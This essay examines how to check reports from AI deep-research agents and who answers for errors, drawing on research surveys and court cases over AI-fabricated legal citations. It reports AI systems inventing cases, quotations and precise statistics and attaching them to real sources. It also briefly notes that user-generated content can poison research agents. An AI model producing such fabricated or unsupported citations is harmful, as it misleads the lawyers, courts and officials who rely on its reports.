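# Checking AI-Assisted Research in Law, Science and Public Policy: Sources, Responsibility and Oversight

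## What an AI research system does and what has to be checked

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question in ordinary language, runs many searches, reads some of the results and writes a long report with citations. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes from documents retrieved by a search and not from memory alone. Simpler systems that use this technique fetch one batch of passages and answer from it, while a deep research agent uses what it has read to guide further searches. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for programmers, lists legal and scientific research among the uses and includes a sample request for a report on the drug semaglutide that could inform healthcare policy.

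The citations in an AI research system's report are there so that a reader can check it. To do that, the reader needs to know each claim's provenance: which source and passage it came from, and what happened to it on the way into the report. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that the open question about AI research systems is whether anyone can verify their claims, not just whether the systems can finish the task. Their survey also covers other kinds of system, including programs that run their own computing experiments. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had the records another researcher would need to reproduce a run.

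### From the question to the cited report

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides an AI research system's work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Someone checking a report needs to divide the work further, because choosing a page, taking a passage from it and attaching a citation go wrong in different ways.

An AI research system starts by turning the user's request into a plan. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, one model asks the user clarifying questions, a model then rewrites the request as a longer brief, and the research model works from that brief. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit the proposed plan before the research starts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits the question into parts and gives each part to a subagent, a separate instance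 of a language model with its own search tools. Early on, when subagents were given only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. A plan can also omit one of the user's conditions. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a job search in which the plan leaves out "full-time". The finished report then answers a slightly different question, even though every citation in it may be sound.

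The system then searches. A search engine returns titles, web addresses and snippets (the line or two of text under each result), and the system must decide which results to open and when it has enough evidence. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues errors from the logs of such runs, including repeating nearly the same query after it has failed and stopping before finding the evidence the task requires. A bad start can also cause a run to fail. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, to the choice of search direction. The share differs from test to test, and that choice probably matters more when looking for one obscure fact than when preparing an ordinary briefing.

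An AI research system cannot always open or read a page. Yu and colleagues list dead links, video and audio that the software cannot read, and sites that block automated visitors. Some systems rely on the search snippet and never open the page. Others open poor pages. People testing early versions of Anthropic's system noticed that it tended to choose content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over academic papers further down the list. Adding instructions about source quality helped. An ordinary citation does not show how much of a source the system read. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes research software for small independent groups, proposes recording this for every source, and gives the example of a document that cites 100 sources, 70 of which the system accessed only as abstracts.

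The system extracts passages from the pages it opens or summarizes them. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare what follows to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. In the three open-source systems they studied, one agent condenses the pages, another turns the result into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Two of the systems summarized each page separately. Errors of content or citation appeared in 0.9% of sampled sentences from one and 14.9% from the other, which ran on a smaller model. The third system summarized all the pages returned by a search together, and 62% of its sampled sentences contained such errors. These figures are rough, because a language model marked the sentences and agreed exactly with human markers on 76% of a small sample. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the errors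 arise when a system merges sources.

The system also has to merge its sources when it writes the final report. Yu and colleagues observed that the model may fill gaps in the evidence from memory, particularly if the user has asked for a format that includes the missing information. When sources conflict, the model may rely on whichever it processed first.

An AI research system can add citations after it has written the report. In Anthropic's design, a separate agent goes through the documents and the written report to find where citations belong. This order doesn't guarantee that the source cited for a sentence is the one the sentence came from. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, the company's software stores a title and a web address for each citation, along with the part of the report it covers. The reader can use the address to open the page but still has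 to find the relevant passage.

A cited page may not contain what the reader expects. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that retrieval software ranks documents by similarity of subject. A claim that a treatment reduces a symptom therefore brings up papers about that treatment and symptom, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. Hirsch and colleagues found that the system with the smallest model repeatedly attached invented but precise statistics to real sources that did not contain them.

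A mistake at any of these points can affect later steps. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs by models released in 2025 and found that later steps often treat an early, unsupported claim as settled. Of the runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% contained errors in the steps leading to it, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence that those steps were sound. Some systems add a reviewer agent to criticise the draft, but Rasheed and colleagues note that this reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer. It can catch a contradiction in the draft, but it will miss a study that neither agent has seen.

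### Five checks on one sentence

Take an invented example. A briefing for a minister contains the sentence "a 2021 trial of 1,200 pupils found that tutoring raised scores by 12%", with a link. Before anyone relies on it, a person has to establish five things:

1. The source exists.
2. Its details are accurate, and so are any quotations from it.
3. It supports the claim.
4. It is reliable and still stands: nobody has retracted it, no court has overruled it, and nobody planted it to mislead.
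5. The report has not left out contrary evidence.

If there was no such trial, and the model produced a plausible title, plausible authors and the name of a real journal, the result is a fabricated citation. The term also covers a quotation that does not appear in its source. Searching for the title will usually expose the fabrication in a few minutes, but a dead link alone proves little, because pages move. The statement about tutoring might still be true, and other trials might support it. But the minister would be citing a trial that never happened, and there would be no document on which to carry out the checks of detail and support.

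Now suppose the trial is real and sound, and shows a 12% gain from tutoring, but the briefing gives its enrolment as 1,200 pupils instead of 120, or includes a quotation that the researchers never wrote. The finding is still correct, but the minister misjudges how strong the evidence is, and an opponent who spots the wrong enrolment figure will doubt the rest of the document.

Citation support means that the cited passage backs the specific claim attached to it. A failure of support is harder to notice when every detail matches. The trial dates from 2021, it had 1,200 pupils, and "12%" appears on the page. But 12% is how much the tutored pupils' scores rose over the school year, and the untutored pupils' scores rose by 11%, so tutoring accounts for about one point of the twelve. Searching the page for "12%" won't reveal the problem; a reader has to read the passage and check what happened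 to the comparison group. Researchers have measured how often real citations fail to support their claims, and the rates differ widely between systems.

A source can also support a claim exactly and still be unreliable. Say the researchers did report a 12% gain over the untutored group, but the journal retracted the paper in 2023 because the test data were faulty. A copy on a university website may carry no notice of this, so the reader has to check the journal's own page or a register of retractions. Similarly, the text of a judgment doesn't change when a higher court overrules it. Rasheed and colleagues cite more than 11,300 retractions by 2024 from investigations at one publisher, Hindawi, into paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale. They also report that fabricated studies written by AI have appeared in Google Scholar. Many web pages let anyone post text, and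 *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) addresses the danger this poses to AI research systems.

In the last case, the trial is real, accurately described and still in good standing, but four larger trials have since found no effect and the briefing mentions none of them. Every link works and every linked page supports its sentence. Checking the links cannot reveal the omission, because they lead only to sources the system kept. *MuninAI* describes one way this happens, in which the search finds a relevant paper but the screening step discards it, so the answer it contained never reaches the final document.

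Zhan and colleagues tested six systems and found that such losses were more likely when only a few retrieved passages contained the evidence than when many repeated it. Among the most relevant material, the systems left the rarer evidence unused 83.6% of the time and the more common evidence 74.4%. The researchers chose their 100 questions to provoke errors, so these rates don't show how often systems omit evidence in ordinary use, but all six left the rarer evidence unused more often. A system could, for example, omit one careful trial of tutoring that had a null result if most of the passages it retrieved came from press releases.

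To find an omission, the reader has to look beyond the report, which might mean running a separate search in different words, consulting a systematic review (a study that gathers the research on a question by a stated method) or calling someone who knows the field. The activity history that OpenAI provides with each report may help the reader find a page that the system opened but did not use, but not a page that no search returned. Developers test for completeness, and Anthropic's criteria include whether a report covers every aspect the user requested. But a briefing could cover the cost, staffing and effects of tutoring, as asked, and still omit the four trials. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that summaries of single papers are improving but that faithful citation and complete coverage are still weak.

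Checking an AI system's output depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compared several ways of using a language model for a review. The push-button version, in which the model chose the papers and wrote the text, seemed competent at first but lacked depth and reliability, and only someone who knew the domain could tell. People often use these tools for subjects they do not know, so they are likely to miss such flaws. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this more likely.

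### Checking, responsibility and liability

Checking a claim means opening the paper, reading the passage and looking for other sources. The person responsible for the claim has to answer when someone asks why it was wrong. A person who is liable faces a legal consequence for the harm, such as an order to pay compensation. One person may have all three roles, but this is unusual in large organisations.

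In the tutoring case, a junior analyst or a piece of software might check the sentence, and a senior official puts her name to the briefing. She is the signer, the person whose name on a filing, paper or report makes them answerable for it. The minister, who has checked nothing, answers to parliament for the programme that follows. Quite possibly nobody is liable. If the tutoring does no good, pupils have lost time and taxpayers have lost money, but courts do not ordinarily award damages for a policy that turned out badly. A consultancy that sold the briefing to the department could be liable under its contract, and an employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if it had no part in it. Much depends on the country and the contract.

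Delegating work to an AI tool does not by itself transfer responsibility for the result or liability for errors. If a department buys a tool to check the citations in a briefing, its officials still have to answer for the briefing. Whether the supplier pays for a missed error depends on the law and the terms of sale.

### Law, science and public policy

The harm a false statement does depends on who is likely to notice it, how soon, and whether anyone can undo its effects. In a contested lawsuit, the other side has a reason to look up every authority, and the judge may do so too. They can discover an invented case within days or weeks, often before the court has decided anything. That protection is weaker when the opponent has no lawyer, and legal advice that no opponent reads does not have it. An appeal can reverse a wrong judgment if someone brings it in time, but it cannot restore months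 already spent in prison.

Peer reviewers read a scientific paper before publication, but they have limited time to check each reference. After that, other researchers have to find any remaining errors, and they may do so only when they try to build on the work, perhaps years later. The journal can correct or retract the paper, but later papers that relied on it stay in print, and if doctors changed a treatment because of it, some patients have already had that treatment.

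A policy briefing may have no reader whose job is to challenge it, and some briefings never become public. Journalists, auditors, academics or opposition politicians may find a mistake in a briefing, possibly after the department has spent money on the policy. A minister can cancel a tutoring scheme that was based on the mistake, but its pupils will not repeat those school years.

### Where the duty to check might lie

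Views on who should check AI-assisted research fall broadly into five groups. Some people hold that whoever signs the work answers for it, whether or not AI was used. Others would also have people certify that they carried out specified checks, or declare whether and how they used AI. A third group would make toolmakers responsible for building in claim-level provenance, a stored link from each claim to the passage and reasoning steps behind it. A fourth wants institutions such as journals, evidence-review bodies and government departments to run the checks themselves. A fifth holds that certain tasks should stay with people, however good the tools and checks become.

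## The view that whoever signs the work answers for it

People who hold this view argue that existing duties are enough. A lawyer who signs a court filing, or a researcher who puts their name on a paper, vouches for its contents however they produced it. Lawyers were already responsible for citing a case that a trainee had misread or that they had copied from an old brief, so no new rule is needed for a case that a chatbot invents. Courts have worked out this argument in the most detail, in a series of disputes over precedents that did not exist.

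### What a lawyer's signature promises

In US federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The lawyer must believe this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". If not, the court can penalise the lawyer, the client or both. The rule applies in the same way whether or not the lawyer used AI.

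In Mata v. Avianca (2023), lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the fake cases listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on its panel, as his colleague Chief Judge Elrod recounted in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). The New York court found nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said existing rules gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role", in an opinion excerpted in the Women's Bar Association of the State of New York's *Ethics and the Use of AI in the Practice of Law* (2024). The court found that the two lawyers and their firm had abandoned that role by filing the fake opinions and then standing by them after it questioned whether they existed, and it fined them $5,000.

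The next year, in Park v. Kim, a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, held that Rule 11 requires lawyers at the very least to read the authorities they rely on. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces the passage, in which the judges added that they could think of no other way to be sure the arguments were sound. Jae Lee, the lawyer for a patient suing her doctor, had cited a non-existent case and admitted that it came from ChatGPT, as Language Log's *The non-culpability of ChatGPT in legal cases* records. According to the legal blog internetcases, Lee pointed out that she had not relied on any specific reasoning in that case. The judges still referred her for possible discipline.

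A lawyer can fulfill the duty to read every case in a brief and still miss a later ruling that overturned one of them, or a contrary case that the brief omits.

The English High Court took a similar view in June 2025, in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank*. It heard the two cases together under its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court, which the law firm Forsters, in *The age of automation*, calls the Hamid jurisdiction. In Ayinde, a barrister named Forey had cited five fake authorities in a claim against a London council. She denied that AI had produced them, and Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that there was no accepted explanation of where they came from. The judges still concluded that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court. According to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for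 practitioners using GenAI* (2025), they did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior, her supervision was in question, and her regulator already had the case.

Forey's denial shows a practical advantage of rules that apply whether or not someone used AI. If the duty to check had applied only to people who used AI, the court would have had to establish that she did. Under the existing rules, citing cases that did not exist was a breach either way.

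### The Fifth Circuit's refusal to add an AI rule

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered and rejected a special rule on AI use. The rule, proposed in November 2023, would have required anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it or that a human had checked the AI's text.

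The Fifth Circuit (2024) compiled 17 public comments, many of them from lawyers who thought the rule unnecessary. Joshua Cottle of San Antonio wrote that Rule 11 already stopped lawyers from "blaming their associates, paralegals, or GPTs". Brian King of New Orleans pointed out that lawyers could always paste text from someone else's brief without checking that the law in it was current or even real. Carolyn Elefant found an example in a 1972 Supreme Court opinion, which describes a man who drafted legal papers for prisoners. When he ran out of real cases, he made some up, including Aesop v. Fables, and other prison drafters started citing them.

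Elefant also had a practical objection. While preparing her comment, she could not tell whether the ordinary search function in Casetext, a legal research service, used generative AI. A lawyer in her position might not know which certificate to sign. A duty to check all citations, whatever their source, would avoid that problem.

Gary Sasso, president of the law firm Carlton Fields, made the opposite objection. His firm had banned generative AI from its legal work, and he thought the proposal was far too weak. A junior lawyer could confirm that the cases in an AI-written brief exist and are described accurately without anyone doing the research that would show which other cases matter. His criticism applies equally to Rule 11 if lawyers treat the rule as only a duty to check the cited cases.

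The Fifth Circuit dropped the proposal in 2024. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, it reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense". Two scholars of AI and evidence, the retired judge Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, welcomed the decision, according to Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. The court's notice itself cited the wrong rule, referring lawyers to one about bankruptcy appeals instead of the one on attorney discipline, according to an article in The National Law Review (2026). The court has since corrected the error. There is no evidence that AI caused it, and anyone who read the cited rule would have noticed it.

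The court applied its existing rules in Fletcher v. Experian in February 2026. Heather Hersh had filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact, and she was the only lawyer to sign it. Most of the cases it cited were real, which made the errors harder to spot. For example, the brief stated that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when it had upheld one. Hersh blamed summaries on free legal websites. The judges looked up the summaries for the cases she cited, did not find the quotations there, and concluded that she had used AI to draft much or all of the brief without checking it. They fined her $2,500 and said that they would probably have been more lenient had she been candid.

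Elrod wrote that the rules "are well equipped to handle these types of cases" and that the problem was getting worse. Both can be true, since a court may have all the power it needs to punish false citations while lawyers keep filing them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit had predicted that the existing rules would also be enough to deter misconduct, but Fletcher does not support that prediction.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

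The most severe penalty in these cases came in a trademark dispute in New York. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a group of sellers, including Affable Avenue. In June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) gives a long account of what happened next.

Two days after the filing, Joel MacMull, who represented another seller, emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the quotations attributed to them. He asked Feldman to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he had lost access to Casetext and could not verify some of his citations, then asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

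Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not penalise him. His response compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal, and contrasted his own conduct with that of the lawyers in Mata. It also attributed to the Mata opinion a quotation that came from an online article about the case. In August he submitted a third document, a proposed reply brief, with another invented case. He had apparently meant to cite a New York decision that he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

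When Failla questioned him under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features, and had not had time to visit a law library where he could have used the main legal databases. He then put the brief through three rounds of AI review: vLex, a citation checker called Paxton AI, and a further AI check. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were invented, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

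Feldman suggested that the automated review had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe him, and found that AI had invented the cases while he was preparing the brief. But she added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he had submitted cases without reading them, and running more software did not count as reading. Apart from the wording of Park, this makes sense because a second program can repeat the first one's mistake or add a new one. Feldman himself said he had accepted changes that he took to be corrections.

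A lawyer can breach the duty to read without meeting the standard for a penalty. In the Second Circuit, a judge who raises a penalty on her own initiative must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. Failla found that Feldman either knew that his way of using AI was likely to produce false citations or deliberately avoided finding out. A lawyer who sincerely trusted a tool once and corrected the mistake immediately might have breached the same duty without acting in bad faith.

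Before ending the case, Failla considered whether a lesser penalty would work. She weighed Feldman's bad faith, the harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors and whether he was likely to repeat them. The pattern counted heavily because he had filed more false citations after she warned him. On February 5, 2026 she entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on whether Flycatcher's claims were right. She left the amount of damages for later.

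Failla also let MacMull apply for his legal costs, and in October 2026 she ordered Feldman to pay him $38,877.59, as The National Law Review (2026) reports. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but she cut the fee portion by 10%, mainly because Feldman worked alone and had limited means. The award gives opposing lawyers a financial reason to look for false citations. This matters to the case for relying on signatures because a duty to answer for mistakes has little force if nobody finds them.

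### Why AI cannot be the author of a scientific paper

Scientific journals attach responsibility to authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose guidance many medical journals follow, requires authors to agree to be accountable for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility. An author has to answer critics and, if the work is wrong, correct or retract it. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, summarize existing guidance as assigning responsibility to human authors, excluding AI systems from authorship and going beyond the signature by requiring authors to disclose substantive AI use.

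Stoyanov and Ilieva express the underlying principle as a formula. For any claim *g*, let *O(g)* be the machine's share of the work, from 0 for entirely human to 1 for entirely machine. *V(g)* equals 1 if people have completed the checks that the claim requires, *R(g)* is the set of people who take responsibility for it, and *P(g)* equals 1 if the authors present the claim as scientifically justified. The condition is:

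*P(g)* = 1 ⟹ *V(g)* = 1 and *R(g)* ≠ ∅

Authors may present a claim as justified only if they have finished checking it and at least one identifiable person answers for it. *O(g)* can take any value, so a result a machine produced from start to finish must meet the same condition as one a person worked out by hand. Completing the checks does not prove the claim true, and the authors may later revise or drop it.

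The formula also shows why a willing signature is not enough. If a model writes a section of a paper and nobody examines its citations or calculations, *R(g)* may contain an author's name but *V(g)* is still 0. Stoyanov and Ilieva add a requirement missing from the formula, that the researcher have real control over the work and be able to correct, redirect or reject it. They do not expect the researcher to repeat every technical step, but to understand the main evidence and reasoning well enough to defend them.

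### When several people share the work

A lawyer who writes and files a brief alone is easy to hold to account for it. But when a team prepares a brief, each person may assume that somebody else has read the cases. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes an Illinois lawsuit against the Chicago Housing Authority in which this happened.

A partner at the firm defending the case used ChatGPT to write part of a post-trial filing. She told the court that she knew AI could hallucinate but did not realise it could invent case law. She also knew that other partners, including the lead lawyer, would review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. He argued that only one of the 58 cases was false. The other side then found 14 places where the cited cases did not support what the filing claimed, including invented quotations and rulings.

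The firm had about 440 lawyers and a policy requiring anyone who used AI to review its output meticulously. Several of its lawyers, including the partner who drafted the text, had published articles on the dangers of unverified AI. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000. It stressed that its focus was not misuse of AI but the false statements and the failure to admit their extent.

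A supporter of the signer's duty can reasonably reply that the lead lawyer had a clear obligation and neglected it. But the signature only determined who would answer to the court afterwards, and the two experienced lawyers filed without agreeing which of them would open the cited cases.

Similar gaps appeared elsewhere. In Ayinde, the law centre that instructed the barrister was a charity with little money and few staff, and it did not usually check whether the cases barristers cited were genuine. In Louisiana, one of four lawyers facing penalties over an AI-assisted brief told the judge that he alone was responsible (DeRosa, 2026, *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu*). A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached their professional duties but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two (Keckley, 2026, Law360). The third was local counsel, who said he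 had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility.

In Ayinde, the High Court extended the duty to heads of barristers' chambers and law firm partners. They must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). The court expects to ask in future cases of this kind whether they did so. This approach still holds a named person responsible, but allows for the fact that the person who signs may not control training, staffing or deadlines.

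### Responsibility without the means to check

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

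Feldman does not fit this description well. He chose the tools, had access to a law library, and received a detailed list of his errors from MacMull. A better example would be an analyst whose department gives her an AI-written report with 100 citations and an hour to approve it. The public would know from her name on the report whom to blame, but she could not have prevented most of its errors.

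Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, state the principle that only people who are able to check the work can bear responsibility for it. They accept that people must be responsible because AI cannot be. But people can check AI output only to a limited extent. An AI search may return 10 to 50 references in ten minutes, and somebody still has to read them. The logs of a complex system are usually too long for a person to review, and a model's explanation of its reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its answer.

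Lotz and Wenzel do not conclude that nobody is responsible, because researchers decide what to hand over to AI and how to review the results, and they can choose to hand over less. For their own article, they used AI to search the literature, summarise papers and extract supporting quotations. They then read every work they cited and caught occasional mistakes, including wrong author names. They could not have surveyed such a broad field in the same time without AI, but they cited no more than they could read.

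A signer who cannot check the work can decline to use the tool, remove the unsupported claim or refuse to sign. Failla made the same point about Feldman: "If Mr. Feldman could not verify a citation, he should not have cited it." This reply is strong when the signer controls the work, as a sole practitioner or a paper's lead author generally does. It is much weaker for the analyst, who may lose her job if she refuses. In her case, the person who chose the tool and set the deadline should bear at least part of the responsibility. Some courts have already taken a junior lawyer's position into account when deciding on a penalty.

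### Should the client or the vendor pay?

In Flycatcher, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against a company that had not written the brief, relying on a 1962 Supreme Court decision that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. This is somewhat fair, because otherwise the other side would suffer for the misconduct of a lawyer it did not choose. And if courts never penalized clients for their lawyers' misconduct, a lawyer could file false citations hoping to help the client and risk only a fine.

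The argument against the default judgment is that most clients cannot check a legal brief, which is why they hire a lawyer. Failla based the judgment on Feldman's conduct and the rule that clients are bound by their lawyer's conduct, without finding that his client, Affable, had known about the false citations. An order requiring Feldman to pay everyone's costs, or barring him from the case, would have put more of the burden on the person at fault. Failla thought only a default would suffice after repeated warnings, but those warnings had not made Affable any better able to check Feldman's work.

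The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice. That may not cover the company's losses, because it would probably have to show that it would have done better with a competent lawyer. Even if it won, it might collect little money unless Feldman has insurance, since Failla had already reduced the costs award because of his limited means. A false citation is not always the reason a client loses, however. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rebukes Atty For Fake Citation In Latest AI Blunder* reports that in Park, the trial court had already dismissed the patient's lawsuit because she repeatedly failed to obey orders to hand over evidence.

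No AI company was a party to any of these cases, so they don't settle whether a vendor could be liable. A vendor sued by a lawyer would have the obvious defence that the lawyer would have prevented the harm by reading the cited cases. A client who sued would have a further difficulty, because clients usually have no contract with their lawyer's software vendor.

A claim against a vendor would be more plausible if it had promised that its product verified citations and the product then approved or introduced a false one. Even then, the lawyer would need evidence of what the software did. Feldman blamed automated checking but could not give Failla a coherent account of how it had produced the errors. A company that knows its model invents cases may have a stronger duty to warn users or reduce the risk, but a clear warning makes it harder for a lawyer to argue that trusting the output was reasonable.

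## The view that people should certify their checks or declare AI use

People who hold this view agree that the signer is responsible for the work, but they think a signature alone is not enough, because a lawyer can sign a brief without finding out whether anyone opened the cases it cites. They want the signer to add a statement, and courts and journals have tried two kinds. In a certification, the signer formally states that someone carried out specified checks. In a declaration of AI use, the signer states whether and how they used AI, which does not show whether anyone checked the result.

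Suppose one lawyer has a chatbot draft a brief, then reads every case it cites and corrects the mistakes. Another writes a brief from memory and looks nothing up. A declaration of AI use would draw the judge's attention to the first brief and away from the second. If the lawyers instead had to certify that they had checked their briefs, only the first could honestly sign. A declaration is more useful when a document's value depends on how someone produced it, as with a witness's account of what she saw.

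### What the signer certifies

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado and five neighbouring states, has adopted one of the most detailed certification rules. In February 2026 it rejected a family's asylum appeal in which their lawyer had cited and quoted a non-existent Tenth Circuit decision. The judges did not penalise him. According to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026), they warned all lawyers that the cases they cite must be real, must contain the quotations attributed to them and must "arguably stand for the propositions for which they are cited".

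In November the court turned much of that warning into Rule 46.5, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, anyone who signs a filing under the rule certifies that a human has independently verified that the cited authorities exist, that the quotations and citations are accurate, that each authority supports the proposition it is cited for, and that the filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations.

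The first three items match the first three checks on the tutoring sentence. The rule has no separate item for whether a case still stands or whether the brief omits contrary cases, although the fourth item partly covers these points. Professional rules already require American lawyers to tell the court about binding decisions that go directly against their client's position, and a lawyer could hardly claim that an overruled case supports her argument.

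Other courts have chosen shorter lists.

| Rule | Status | What the signer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, Rule 46.5 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Authorities exist; quotations and citations are accurate; each authority supports its proposition; the filing complies with rules and ethical duties |
| Ontario, amended Rule 4.06.1 | September 2026 | Authorities are genuine and support the argument |
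| Florida, Rule 2.515(d) | June 2026 | Authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately |
| Texas, proposed changes to three rules | Preliminary approval; no final order by December 1, 2026 | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabrications |

The differences matter most when a lawyer cites a real case for something it did not decide. In Ontario or the Tenth Circuit, that lawyer has given a false certificate. She may not have done so under the Texas proposal, which, as Baker Botts points out, does not cover whether an authority supports the point it is cited for. Courts can still penalise her under other rules.

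Still, one reason to prefer the shorter list is that anyone can check whether a case exists, while lawyers often disagree in good faith about what it supports. An opinion article, The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026), asked the court to explain that a defensible reading of a case is enough, since a lawyer can read a case reasonably and still lose the argument. The court's February warning allowed for this with the word "arguably". If judges treated every losing interpretation as a false certification, lawyers would have reason to avoid arguments that might change the law.

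### Duplication and box-ticking

Opponents say that certificates duplicate existing duties. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* points out that a Colorado disciplinary judge needed no special rule to suspend a lawyer in November 2023 for filing a motion with fictitious cases from ChatGPT. The Fifth Circuit dropped its own proposed certificate in 2024 for much the same reason.

A certificate might make a difference before a lawyer files, a possibility the Colorado case does not address. Rule 11 concerns what the signer believes after a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers can differ over what is reasonable, whereas Rule 46.5 concerns whether a human verified the citations. In the Chicago Housing Authority case, the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cases. A certificate naming that check would have given him a reason to ask who had done it. The gain is smaller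 if the signer only has to certify to the best of her knowledge after reasonable inquiry, as in the Tenth Circuit's September draft.

Certifying may also become routine. In the Tenth Circuit, a lawyer's signature counts as the certificate, so she can sign without thinking about the four checks. A separate form might prompt her to think about them the first few times, but after that her office would probably copy the form from one filing to the next.

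In Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners (2026), a British tax tribunal made a certificate harder to sign carelessly. The taxpayer's written argument had contained inaccurate AI-written summaries of cases. Mondaq's *AI In The Courtroom* describes how, for the next hearing, the tribunal ordered the taxpayer's side to state that it had checked every reference, case summary and statement of fact, to quote directly from the judgments, and to attach them in full. A party cannot attach a judgment that does not exist, and the other side can compare the quotations with the originals without searching for them. The tribunal imposed this on one party that had already made mistakes. Requiring full judgments with every filing would make short arguments very bulky, though a link to each judgment might work nearly as well.

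Certification is hardest for people without lawyers. The Tenth Circuit's rule applies to them too, as Henderson (2026) notes in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. Someone representing herself may not know how to find a judgment or tell whether it supports her point. If she certifies that she has done both and is wrong, the court may treat the issue as waived, strike out her filing or dismiss her appeal. The National Law Review's article recommended examples in plain language, a chance to correct minor mistakes and sanctions that take account of the filer's conduct. These measures would help, as would free access to case law. But exempting people without lawyers altogether would leave their opponents to pay for searches for cases that do not exist.

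### Should the rule mention AI?

The Tenth Circuit's draft rule of September 2026 was narrower and applied only to documents prepared with the help of generative AI. The clerk of the court said it was meant to address the growing use of that technology by lawyers and people representing themselves. After the comment period, the court extended the certificate to all filings. According to Baker Botts, the last sentence of the adopted rule gives the certificate "the same force and effect" whether or not AI helped to prepare the document.

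Press accounts differ on which filings the rule covers. Henderson describes a rule for filings that use AI, while *In A First, 10th Circuit Addresses AI With New Rules* (Keckley, 2026) reports that it requires human review of all submissions. The sentence from the adopted rule supports Keckley. A lawyer who relied on Henderson's account might conclude that a brief written without AI needs no certificate.

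Baker Botts gives no reason for the change. One possible reason is that the draft would have been hard to apply. The National Law Review had asked whether it would cover documents where AI was used only for grammar or formatting, a question that doesn't arise when the rule covers every document. The broader rule also covers errors that have nothing to do with AI. Lawyers who never use AI must now certify too, though this adds little to their existing duties.

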